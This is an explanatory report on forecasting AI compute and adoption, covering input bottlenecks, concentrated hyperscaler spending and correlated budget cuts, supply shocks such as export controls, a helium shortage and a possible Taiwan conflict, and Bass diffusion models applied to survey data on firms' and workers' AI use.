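Largest possible compute = the lowest, across all inputs, of (available input ÷ input needed per unit of compute)

The inputs to compute include electric power, memory, money, and advanced packaging, the factory step that joins a processor to its memory. At any one time, only the scarcest input limits growth. Suppose memory makers can supply AI companies with twice as much memory next year, and new chips get 1.5 times as much performance from each unit of memory (both numbers are invented). Then new compute can grow at most threefold, however much power is available. A forecast of two- to fivefold growth should be narrowed to two-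 to threefold. The lower end should stay the same because companies may not reach the limit.

A forecaster can project power and buildings by counting construction projects. By January 2028, Meta's Hyperion site should have about 2.5 times the capacity of today's largest data center. At fivefold growth a year, training compute would rise 6.5-fold in the 14 months from Epoch AI's November 2026 update to that date. Larger sites alone won't provide that much, so for the trend to continue, companies would also have to train for longer, use several sites at once, or devote a larger share of a site to one model. They may well do so, which makes the size of the largest site a limit they can exceed. Counting projects works best about two years ahead, because companies still have time to start sites that would open later than that.

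Money is probably the most important limit over longer periods. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, up from $39 billion a year earlier. If compute sold keeps growing 2.5-fold a year and performance per dollar 1.49-fold, spending has to grow by about 68% a year. By the end of 2028 it would reach an annual rate of $1.1 trillion, excluding buildings and power. That isn't impossible, but the chips would have to earn a great deal. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI infrastructure at about $50 billion. Ignoring running costs, a gigawatt would earn that back in 15 months at the rents in short contracts, or in 2.7 to 5.2 years at five-year rates. Volatile rental prices therefore affect the steadier trend in total compute, because investors pay for more data centers when rents are high and would pay for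 fewer in a glut.

The same problem applies to training budgets. Epoch AI thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. If the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year, it will be 150 times higher after four years. If that run costs $1 billion today (again an assumption), the largest run in 2030 would cost $150 billion.

If budgets stopped growing now and only performance per dollar continued to improve, training compute would grow 3.3-fold in three years instead of 126-fold. The simple formula above, with its assumed volatility, gives growth that low only about a one-in-10,000 chance. The real chance is surely much higher, because the formula does not account for abrupt changes such as a collapse in investment. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance of a budget freeze should lower the bottom of the 90% range from about 25-fold growth to about threefold, but the central forecast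 would hardly change.

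## Does it matter that a few companies make most of the decisions?

The chance of a freeze in AI budgets depends on how many companies set them and how often those companies change course together. Five companies own most of the world's AI compute. Having so few makes spending easier to forecast for the next year or so, because they announce their plans. Longer forecasts are riskier, because a few companies with the same suppliers, customers and lenders could all cut back at once.

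### What concentration does to the error of a total

Dividing the typical company's error by the square root of the number of companies works only if the companies are equal in size. Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, uses a version that works for any sizes. Suppose each company typically misses its own forecast by *s*, and company *i* makes up a share *w*ᵢ of the total. Its miss then moves the total by *w*ᵢ*s*. If the misses are independent, their squares add up, so

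error of the total = *s* × √*H*, where *H* = *w*₁² + *w*₂² + *w*₃² + …

Large companies dominate *H* because it uses squared shares. One company with a 20% share adds ten times as much to it as ten companies with 2% each combined. If *s* is 30%, the typical error in the total is 1.3% for 500 equal companies and 13% for five.

Gabaix applied the formula to the United States, where a typical firm's productivity varies by about 12% a year. If the economy consisted of a million equal firms, their separate surprises would move total output by only 0.012%. Because real firms differ so much in size, √*H* was 5.3% in 2008, which gives 0.63%, about fifty times as much. He also found that surprises at the 100 largest firms could explain about a third of the variation in the country's output growth. His argument depends on big firms being about as volatile as small ones. If Walmart doubles its number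 of stores, the same decisions affect the new stores and the old ones, so the firm gets no steadier. Likewise, one budget decision at a cloud company can affect all fifty of its data centers.

The formula needs another term if companies tend to miss in the same direction. If *r* is the correlation between any two companies' misses, the variance of the total is

*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)*H*)

With *s* at 30%, the typical error of the total is:

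| Correlation *r* | 500 equal companies | Five equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 21% | 23% |

At a correlation of 0.5 between companies, having a hundred times as many of them barely improves the forecast. So the number of AI companies matters much less than how similarly they behave. Even a 23% error is modest for something growing as fast as the amount of compute sold. The bigger problem is that correlation makes extreme outcomes more likely.

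### How few buyers there are

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. If the five had equal shares and many small owners held the rest, *H* would be 0.10, and independent errors of 30% would give the total an error of about 9.5%. Both figures are actually a little higher because the five companies' shares are unequal, with Google's the largest.

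Their capital spending, which covers data centers, chips and other long-lived equipment, is easier to observe. The investor and blogger Charles Fitzgerald collected the figures in the table in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), except for Microsoft's third-quarter figure, which comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

| Company | 2026 budget, as of January | 2026 budget, as of October | Change at midpoint | Spent in third quarter |
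|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | +10% | $78.7bn |
| Google | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | +11% | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | $140bn or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170bn | +21% | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | +12% | $34.9bn |
| Total | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | +13% | $210bn |

*H* is 0.26 for these four budgets, about what it would be if all four were equal. The budgets also include spending on things other than AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the company's third-quarter spending, and much of the rest went to its other businesses.

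The companies that train the largest models are just as few. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Its central estimates for December 2025 add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, about 30% of all the AI compute that chip companies had sold by then. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use from cloud companies.

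Anthropic and OpenAI are also increasing their compute spending unusually fast. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. He found that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Total spending on AI chips has been growing only about 1.7-fold a year, so it depends more and more on these two customers.

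Nvidia sells most of the world's AI compute, and its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI. Google's TPUs are the main alternative. Epoch AI estimates in its *Publications* that Broadcom, which supplies them, doubled its TPU shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. That quarter's shipments equalled a tenth of all the AI compute sold through 2025, so a single product can noticeably change the world total.

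### Why the companies' decisions move together

A second large chip designer makes buyers less dependent on Nvidia, but the two designers' chip supplies are still linked. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the processors for both Nvidia's chips and Google's. Both kinds of chip also need advanced packaging and fast memory, so a shortage of either can hold back every buyer at once. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies packaging and memory as the bottlenecks on AI chip production in 2025.

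The cloud companies also share customers. In October, Parekh went through Anthropic's draft share prospectus and listed commitments of $111 billion to Google's cloud business, $110 billion to Amazon's and $31 billion to Microsoft's. If Anthropic's sales disappointed, three of the four largest spenders would have a reason to build less. Each company also fears falling behind if it spends less than the others, and all are betting that more compute will produce better and more profitable models. So when one cuts its budget, the others feel less pressure to keep spending and may start to doubt the bet.

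The budget revisions in 2026 fit this account. All four companies ended up above their January figures, and the total rose by 13%, about as much as the average company's budget. If the revisions had been independent, the total would typically have moved about half as much as a single company's budget. This is weak evidence, because four independent companies would all revise in the same direction about one time in eight, and companies that habitually announce cautious budgets would produce the same pattern. Revisions also offset each other between July and October, when Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion and Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

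Competition can also steady the total. If customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic, OpenAI needs less compute and Anthropic needs more. SpaceX, which built data centers for its own models, now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google. For surprises of this kind, *r* may be slightly negative, and at −0.1 the error for five equal companies falls from 13% to 10%. For a credit squeeze or a general loss of faith in AI's profits, *r* would be close to 1. Any single value of *r* averages over these different cases, so a correlation measured in calm years will probably be too low for a crisis.

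### What a joint cut would do to compute

Finance is probably the most likely cause of a joint cut, because the largest spenders can no longer pay for everything out of current earnings. The combined free cash flow of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at all but Microsoft.

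Borrowing has filled part of the gap. The Bank of England expects large technology firms to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Bank puts the total exposure of six companies, including debt, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, at just over $4 trillion, according to Faisal's *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (2026).

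In November the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called this financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In circular financing, a supplier puts money into a customer, who spends it on the supplier's products, so trouble at either firm hurts both. The Bank thinks the growing links make it more likely that stress in one area will spread to others, but it found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far and that the British financial system had held up well. It gave no probability for a collapse in AI investment, so its warning is a reason to expect companies to cut investment together if trouble comes, but much weaker evidence about whether trouble will come.

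Investors' doubts have not yet led the companies to cut their budgets. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in one day in late October, after its earnings fell short of expectations. It kept its 2026 budget and still expects to spend significantly more in 2027.

The effect of a cut on compute is easy to work out roughly if performance per dollar keeps improving at Epoch AI's rate of 1.49-fold a year. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year for some time, about 60% of all installed compute is less than a year old. Assuming that companies retire no chips, the following year would look like this:

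| Spending on AI chips | Compute sold, compared with the year before | Installed compute at the end of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 68%, the recent pace | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| Stays flat | 1.5× | 1.9× |
| Falls 30% | 1.04× | 1.6× |
| Falls 60% | 0.6× | 1.4× |

Sales would shrink only if spending fell by more than a third. Installed compute would keep growing even then, because companies would still have the chips they already own. Chip sellers would probably also lower their prices in a slump, which would limit the drop in sales, and Nvidia's margins leave it plenty of room to do so. A joint cut would therefore sharply slow the growth of compute without reversing it, and forecast errors would come mostly from several slow years in a row. Three years of flat spending would leave yearly sales at about a fifth of what the trend implies.

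The weight to give a cut like this depends heavily on how correlated the companies' forecast errors are. If a forecaster expects 68% growth and spending falls by 30%, it ends up 58% below the forecast. If five equal companies each had errors that followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30%, a shortfall that large would happen about once in 150,000 years with independent errors and about once in 170 years with a correlation of 0.5. A planner would ignore the first risk altogether but not the second, though both estimates surely understate the risk because big misses are more common than a bell curve implies.

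### How far ahead the budgets help

Four large public companies that publish their plans can be easier to forecast than hundreds of buyers that don't, because *s* depends on what the forecaster knows. Judging by the October figures, someone who used the January budgets as forecasts would have been off by about 14% for a typical company. Even if all four companies always missed in the same direction, the error of their total would be no more than 14%, compared with 21% for 500 companies with 30% errors and a correlation of 0.5.

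Shorter-term forecasts can be even more accurate. In February 2026 Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $155.1 billion in the first quarter, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the actual figure at $156.1 billion. That was an easy test because part of the quarter had already passed.

For 2027 the companies have so far given only qualitative guidance. Amazon, for example, says it will spend "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a combined trillion dollars, which would be 37% more than in 2026 but well short of the 68% growth that would keep compute sales on trend. If chips take the same share of the budgets as before, these four companies' purchases of compute would then grow about twofold instead of 2.5-fold. The companies may well raise their plans again, as they did in 2026. Raising them by 13% would bring the growth in compute purchases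 to about 2.3-fold, so a forecast for 2027 should probably be slightly below the trend.

Contracts and construction give some information about 2028. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its 2026 budget, and data centers that will open in 2028 are already under way. But only 35% of what Google spent on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on data centers, while about 65% went on servers and networking equipment. A company that loses confidence can finish a building and leave part of it empty, so a count of construction projects overstates how much compute is certain to arrive.

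Beyond 2028, the reliability of long contracts depends on whether the customers who signed them can pay. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic has more than $895 billion of spending commitments, about $448 billion of which is due before the end of 2030. The amount due by then averages about $105 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion at an annual rate. Revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, so Anthropic may well be able to pay, but it told investors that much of this revenue is not under long-term contract. Its suppliers' multi-year plans therefore depend, in effect, on sales that customers could stop within months.

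Through the end of 2027, the published plans therefore matter more than the risk that the companies will cut back together. The year 2028 is a mixed case, and from 2029 onwards that risk should account for most of the forecast's uncertainty. At a correlation of 0.5, dividing the spending among five equal companies reduces the variation in the total only as much as dividing it among 1.7 independent ones would, so forecasting the world's AI budget for these later years is almost like forecasting a single company's decision.

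## How do wars, export controls and supply failures change a compute forecast?

Wars, government restrictions and supply failures can leave buyers short of compute even when they are willing to spend. Since 2022, most such shocks have changed who gets chips much more than how many the world makes, but a conflict over Taiwan could also reduce the number made.

### Adding a shock to a trend

To add a shock to a forecast, you need its yearly probability, the share of output it removes, how long it lasts, and whether output then catches up to its earlier trend or grows from the lower level.

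Suppose a shock has a 5% chance of starting in any year. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Suppose also that the shock stops growth for two years in quarterly chip sales, which normally grow 2.5-fold a year. The trend line rises 6.25-fold in that time, so sales end at about a sixth of the trend. If growth then resumes at the old rate, the gap never closes, and sales reach every later level two years late. To return to the trend within four years of resuming growth, sales would have to grow almost fourfold a year.

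If the shock also removes a share *f* of output at the start, and growth *g* then stops for *d* years,

shortfall = *g*ᵈ ÷ (1 − *f*)

For example, a 30% loss followed by one year without growth leaves sales 3.6 times below trend (2.5 ÷ 0.7).

How well chip output recovers from a shock depends on whether the shock stops production or the construction of new factories. If chip factories close for three months while builders keep working on new ones, output can return to trend as soon as the closed factories reopen. The only loss is that quarter's chips, which would have been about a fifth of all installed compute at that point but only 3% of the much larger total two years later. If the shock stops construction instead, no new capacity is ready to start up, and output continues from the lower level.

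The table adds the two-year shock to a forecast of sales five years ahead. It assumes that ordinary errors are typically a factor of 2, that at most one shock occurs, and that sales do not catch up afterward.

| Growth in yearly sales after five years | Without the shock | With a 5% yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 90% range | 31× | 10× |
| Median | 98× | 77× |
| Top of the 90% range | 305× | 280× |

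Including the shock lowers the median by about a fifth, which is little in a range this wide, but it lowers the bottom of the range by two-thirds. A chart with a single "most likely" line would therefore look much the same with or without the shock, even though the shock has nearly a one-in-four chance of happening. The shock makes less difference when ordinary errors are wider. If those errors were typically a factor of 4, the bottom would fall by about half, from 10-fold to 5-fold.

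### Export controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but the rules keep changing. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025, and that the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 Washington began considering individual applications to sell China the H200, a powerful older Nvidia chip. On 19 November it began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because it suspected that chips were reaching China through those countries. There have been at least four major changes in 23 months. Another within a year is likely, but nobody can say with much confidence whether it will tighten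 or loosen the controls.

The chip sales affected have been small compared with the world total. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those sales were 2.2% of the $107.6 billion in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter. A series that grows 2.5-fold a year makes up for a loss that size in nine days. Other customers would probably take the capacity anyway, because demand still far exceeded supply in October, according to TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei.

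Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, assuming no sales of data-center compute to China. That is 12% more than last quarter, but secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) notes that the coming quarter has an extra week. Revenue per week would rise only about 4%, after rising 20% last quarter. The loss of sales to China accounts for about two percentage points of that slowdown. Much of the rest may be due to Nvidia's caution, as companies often beat their own forecasts.

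Beijing has also restricted imports, to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 performs about as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips equal roughly 3% of all the AI compute sold through 2025. A forecast of running compute should allow for stockpiles like this, because the chips have been made but nobody can use them for now.

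The November rule had wider effects than its text required. It largely exempts companies headquartered in the United States, which own most of the world's AI compute. But The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. As long as chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell the held-back servers elsewhere, so a short halt should mainly change where the compute is, though a long one could leave finished data centers empty.

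Even the distribution has probably shifted less than regulators intended. A Bloomberg investigation, reported by The Verge and summarised in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), found banned Nvidia Blackwell chips in at least two Chinese data centers linked to Megaspeed, a company the US has since blacklisted.

World sales of AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, the first full year of export controls on China. Sales might have grown faster without the controls, but any effect on the total is too small to detect amid such rapid growth. If chips become plentiful, the controls will reduce total sales more, because Nvidia will no longer have other buyers waiting for the chips it can't sell to China.

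### The war on Iran and the helium shortage

The war on Iran is a better test of whether a supply failure can reduce the world total, because it cut the supply of helium, which every advanced chip factory needs to carry heat away from silicon wafers. Qatar produces about a third of the world's helium as a by-product of natural gas. The war began on 28 February 2026. On 2 March Iran attacked Ras Laffan, Qatar's main gas complex, and Qatar suspended exports. The suspension took 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month off the market, and prices doubled within about two weeks, according to *Helium shortage threatens semiconductor industry* (Aris, 2026).

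Taiwan looked especially exposed. Hsiao (2026), in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*, found that Taiwan's chipmakers had bought nearly 88% of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier. In March, Chan (2026), in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar*, warned that shortages would start to cause problems within weeks and threaten the supply of chips that the AI boom depends on. An expert quoted in The National's *Iran war puts endangered helium supplies at risk as Qatar halts exports* (2026) thought that other sources could replace only about half of the lost helium.

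In April, Oxford Economics' *Chip sector has enough helium, for now* (2026) forecast that the war would not severely disrupt chip production, mainly because chipmakers could easily outbid other users for helium. Chipmaking takes about 24% of the world's helium, according to BISI's *Helium Supply Shock and Semiconductor Volatility*. If the world lost 30% of its supply and replaced half of it, it would be 15% short. Chipmakers could still get all they needed if everyone else cut back by about a fifth (15 ÷ 76). Large chipmakers also had reserves and recycling equipment.

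The Oxford Economics forecast has held up so far. The helium shortage had lasted seven months when CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* appeared in October. Yet TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41.2% higher in dollars than a year earlier, according to Nordqvist's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* (2026). The company also raised its growth forecast for 2026 from just over 40% to about 44%. A chemist interviewed for Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) had not heard of any plant closing, though one American chipmaker said that one of its three suppliers was rationing deliveries. Higher prices can also raise revenue, so these figures don't prove that chip output was unaffected, but they are hard to reconcile with a severe shortage.

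The war also exposed data centers in the Gulf to attack. Delaying a new data center there would mostly send its chips elsewhere. Destroying a working one would reduce the world's total compute only slightly. Even the world's largest data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has less compute than Broadcom shipped to Google in the third quarter of 2026.

### Rare-earth controls

China refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, polishing powders and chipmaking machines. It began requiring export licences for seven of them in April 2025. In October it announced much broader rules, including case-by-case review of exports for use in advanced chips. It suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met.

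Spending on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 was still about 50% higher than a year earlier, so the effect on compute was too small to see. This is weak evidence about what strict controls would do, because China suspended the broader rules before most of them took effect. A real cut-off would probably affect new chipmaking machines before it affected working factories. The world's total compute would be affected later, and catching up would be slow because new factories would open late.

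### A conflict over Taiwan

Chipmakers got through the helium shortage because they could turn to other sellers and outbid other buyers. A blockade of Taiwan could cut off imports of gases and fuel from every seller, as well as exports of finished chips.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, in *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), estimated that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity for making the most advanced processors. That share has probably fallen since, as TSMC has opened a plant in Arizona, but it won't fall quickly. TSMC plans 13 more advanced factories in Taiwan over the next few years and only five or six abroad (张, *台积电法说会*). The 2021 study also estimated that permanently replacing Taiwan's contract chip factories would take at least three years and $350 billion, and demand for advanced chips is now much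 higher than it was then.

Suppose a war removes 80% of the world's AI chip output and sales don't grow for three years. The trend line would rise 15.6-fold in that time, so yearly sales would end at 1/78 of the trend level. Installed compute would fall less far behind, because most existing chips are outside Taiwan and would keep running. It would grow by about a third over the three years, ending at about 1/11 of its trend level.

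Published forecasts of a conflict over Taiwan disagree widely, partly because they cover different events. An invasion, a blockade and any use of force have different odds, and only some of them would stop chip exports. In the Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2025* survey, 65% of the experts who responded expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from half in the previous survey. That figure is the share of experts who expect an attack, not the probability of one. A 65% chance over ten years would mean a yearly risk of about 10%, while a 10% chance over ten years would mean a yearly risk of about 1%.

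The disagreement about the odds makes a huge difference to the lower end of a forecast. With the same ordinary errors as in the table above, this war would change a five-year forecast of chip sales as follows:

| Growth in yearly sales after five years | No risk of war | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of the 90% range | 31× | 14× | 0.9× |
| Median | 98× | 93× | 75× |

At a 5% yearly risk, the bottom of the range is slightly below today's sales. A single range also hides that the low outcomes all come from one cause. A forecast is clearer if it gives a range for a world without a war, then states the war's probability and effect separately. The size of the loss supports Sarma and colleagues' advice to plan for a Taiwan crisis even if it seems unlikely, at least for anyone who depends on a steady supply of new chips.

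### Do shocks wash out?

Compute has kept growing through a pandemic, export controls, a war and a memory shortage. Forecasters can often ignore small shocks, because growth soon makes up for the loss when other suppliers exist and factory building continues.

But a smooth curve makes past shocks look smaller than they were. The compute used to train leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, according to Epoch AI. On a logarithmic chart of that growth, a 30% shortfall takes up only 4% of the height, so a reader could easily miss a shortfall that was obvious to a company counting on those chips that year.

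A series also does not automatically return to its old path after a bad year. A forecaster who expects sales to catch up should be able to say where the extra capacity will come from.

The largest shocks are missing from the data. Epoch AI's trends in training compute and chip sales cover only years in which Taiwan kept exporting chips, so fitting a curve to them can't show how likely a war over Taiwan is or how much damage it would do. A longer record helps only a little. TSMC was founded in 1987 and has never operated through such a war. The chance of 39 years without one would be 68% if the yearly risk had been a constant 1%, and 14% if it had been 5%. The record therefore favours the lower figure, but it is a weaker guide to the coming years if China's growing military strength has raised the risk.

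## Can models of technology diffusion forecast AI adoption?

Demand for all this compute depends on how many people and firms use AI and how much of their work they do with it. Diffusion models, which describe how new products spread, can forecast the number of users a year or so ahead, though not much better than extrapolating a straight line. Longer-range forecasts depend on where growth will level off, and early data contain very little information about that. The amount of work people do with AI is harder to forecast than the number of users, and probably matters more.

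### The S-shaped curve and the Bass model

New products usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again once most of the people who want them have them. On a graph, the share of users over time looks like a stretched letter S. In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass explained this shape by supposing that some people adopt a product independently, while others copy the people who already use it:

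dF/dt = (*p* + *q*F)(1 − F)

F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, so 1 − F is the share who have not. Each year, a fraction *p* of those remaining adopt independently. A further fraction *q*F adopt by imitation, which grows as there are more users to imitate.

With *p* = 0.03 and *q* = 0.38, which are close to the averages for past products, 3% of eventual adopters join per year at the start, when F is 0. When F reaches 0.2, the rate is (0.03 + 0.076) × 0.8, or 8.5% a year. When F reaches 0.8, imitation is much stronger but few people are left to adopt, so the rate falls to 6.7%.

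Growth is fastest in between, where more users and fewer remaining non-users exactly offset each other. That happens at F = (*q* − *p*)/2*q*, which is 0.46 here. To find the date, one solves the equation for F at time *t*:

F(*t*) = (1 − e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*)) ÷ (1 + (*q*/*p*) e^(−(*p*+*q*)*t*))

Setting this equal to (*q* − *p*)/2*q* gives

peak time = ln(*q*/*p*) ÷ (*p* + *q*) = ln(12.7) ÷ 0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

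After this bend, the number of new users falls each year. To turn F into a share of all firms or workers, the forecaster multiplies it by a ceiling, the share that will ever adopt. The forecaster must either estimate this ceiling from the data or guess it.

### Why early data do not reveal the ceiling

The US Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a copy of the series by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows the share using AI rising from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. Many Bass curves pass through both points. The table shows two that start from zero at ChatGPT's release in November 2022, one with a ceiling of 40% of firms (*p* = 0.066, *q* = 0.71) and the other with a ceiling of 90% (*p* = 0.044, *q* = 0.33).

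| Date | Measured | Curve with 40% ceiling | Curve with 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-November 2025 | 17.3% | 17.3% | 17.3% |
| Early May 2026 | 19.5% | 21.2% | 21.0% |
| Early October 2026 | 24.6% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| End of 2027 | | 33% | 36% |
| End of 2028 | | 36% | 45% |
| End of 2030 | | 39% | 62% |

In May the curves differ by 0.2 percentage points, while the survey result sometimes moves by more than a point in two weeks. The 40% curve bends in December 2025, and even nine months of data after that are not enough to distinguish it from a curve that bends in spring 2028.

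The measured share did not follow either curve closely. It rose by 2.2 points in the first half of the period and by 5.1 in the second. This acceleration is some evidence against the 40% ceiling, under which growth should already be slowing. But the Bass model assumes that *p*, *q* and the ceiling stay fixed, and AI products keep improving, so the faster growth may reflect better products rather than an early stage of the curve.

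The choice of ceiling hardly affects the forecast for the end of 2027. Extending the past year's growth in a straight line gives 34% of firms, which is between the two curves, so a reasonable forecast is about 34%, with a range of perhaps 29% to 40%. The choice matters more by 2030, when the two curves are 23 points apart.

It is also easy to mistake a short decline in measured adoption for a change in the trend. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, recalls a September 2025 chart showing that AI use by firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12% over the summer. The Census Bureau then broadened its question, so later figures are not comparable with those. On the new question, use by firms of that size rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

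A survey of workers now contains a similar hint. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, the share of employed adults who use generative AI for their job rose by 3.4 percentage points in the last quarter of 2025, then by 2.7 and 1.8 points in the next two quarters. If the largest gain marked the bend, and *p* and *q* had the typical values above, the ceiling would be about 85% of workers. But with roughly 3,500 workers in each survey, the drop from 3.4 to 1.8 points is no larger than its sampling error.

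Usage among groups that adopted AI early gives some evidence about the ceiling that the curve does not. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 87% of computer and information research scientists use AI at work, compared with 5% of animal caretakers. The ceiling for all workers is an average across occupations such as these. A 40% ceiling is too low, because 45% of workers already use AI for their jobs, but an 85% ceiling would require many hands-on occupations to adopt it too.

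### Ever, weekly, daily, or by the hour

The latest US figures in this table run from 2% to 55%, mostly because they measure different things.

| Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 25.0% (1 November 2026) |
| Workers who have ever used AI on the job | | 55% (March 2026) |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% (third quarter 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter 2026) |
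| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter 2026) |
| Workers who use AI daily | 4% (second quarter 2023) | 13% (first quarter 2026) |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter 2026) |
| Work hours saved by generative AI | 1.4% (fourth quarter 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter 2026) |

The 55% comes from the Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), which is based on questions about 11 kinds of task. The daily figures are from the polling company Gallup, as reported in The Decoder's *Nearly half of US workers now use AI on the job* and The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026). The weekly and work-hours figures are from the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, by Bick, Blandin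 and Deming, gives the hours saved.

The surveys give similar results when they use the same definition of AI use. Of the workers who told the Census Bureau they had ever used AI on the job, 70% had used it in the past week and 24% had used it every day that week. That is 38.5% and 13% of all workers, almost the same as the 39.2% and 13% in the other two surveys. So the wide spread in headline numbers comes mainly from different definitions rather than bad measurement.

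AI adoption is harder to measure among firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI, nearly four times the share the Census Bureau reported for American firms that winter. The executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, so the 69% alone does not show that AI has transformed business.

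The measures also grow at different rates. Between 2023 and early 2026, the share of workers who used AI at least a few times a year rose 2.4-fold, from 21% to 50%, while daily use more than tripled. A curve for "ever used" must flatten first, because people can try AI for the first time only once but can keep finding new uses for it for years. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found evidence of this in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), which asked workers which of their occupation's ten most important tasks they did and which they regularly used AI for. Experienced users relied on AI for more of their tasks, and people whose jobs suited AI were also more likely to use it outside work. These results fit the idea that people need to learn to use AI only once, and that each new use then takes little effort. If that is right, the work-hours curve will keep rising after the number of users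 levels off.

Work hours are the best of these measures for judging AI's economic importance, but also the roughest. In Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, workers choose from brackets for how many days they used AI and for how long each day. Someone who works five eight-hour days and used it on "more than one" day, for 15 minutes to an hour each time, could have used it for between half an hour and four hours in total, or 1.25% to 10% of the week. The published figure uses the midpoint. The bounds for the whole workforce in late 2024 were 1.6% and 6.6%. The growth of the midpoint is probably more reliable than its level, since the brackets stay the same from one survey to the next.

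The firm survey faces a different risk, which is that new wording could change firms' answers. Since 19 October 2026, an executive order has required the Census Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", formerly known as AI. The share went from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%, so the new name has had no visible effect so far.

### How the forecasts did

Firms' plans have been a decent guide. Plans from around the turn of 2026 implied that 22% of firms would be using AI. That still looked too optimistic in May, but the share reached 21.8% in late July. Adoption then exceeded firms' plans. Between December and May, the Census Bureau found that 20% to 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and 25% were using it in the two weeks to 1 November. Firms know which purchases they have approved but can't anticipate products that don't exist yet.

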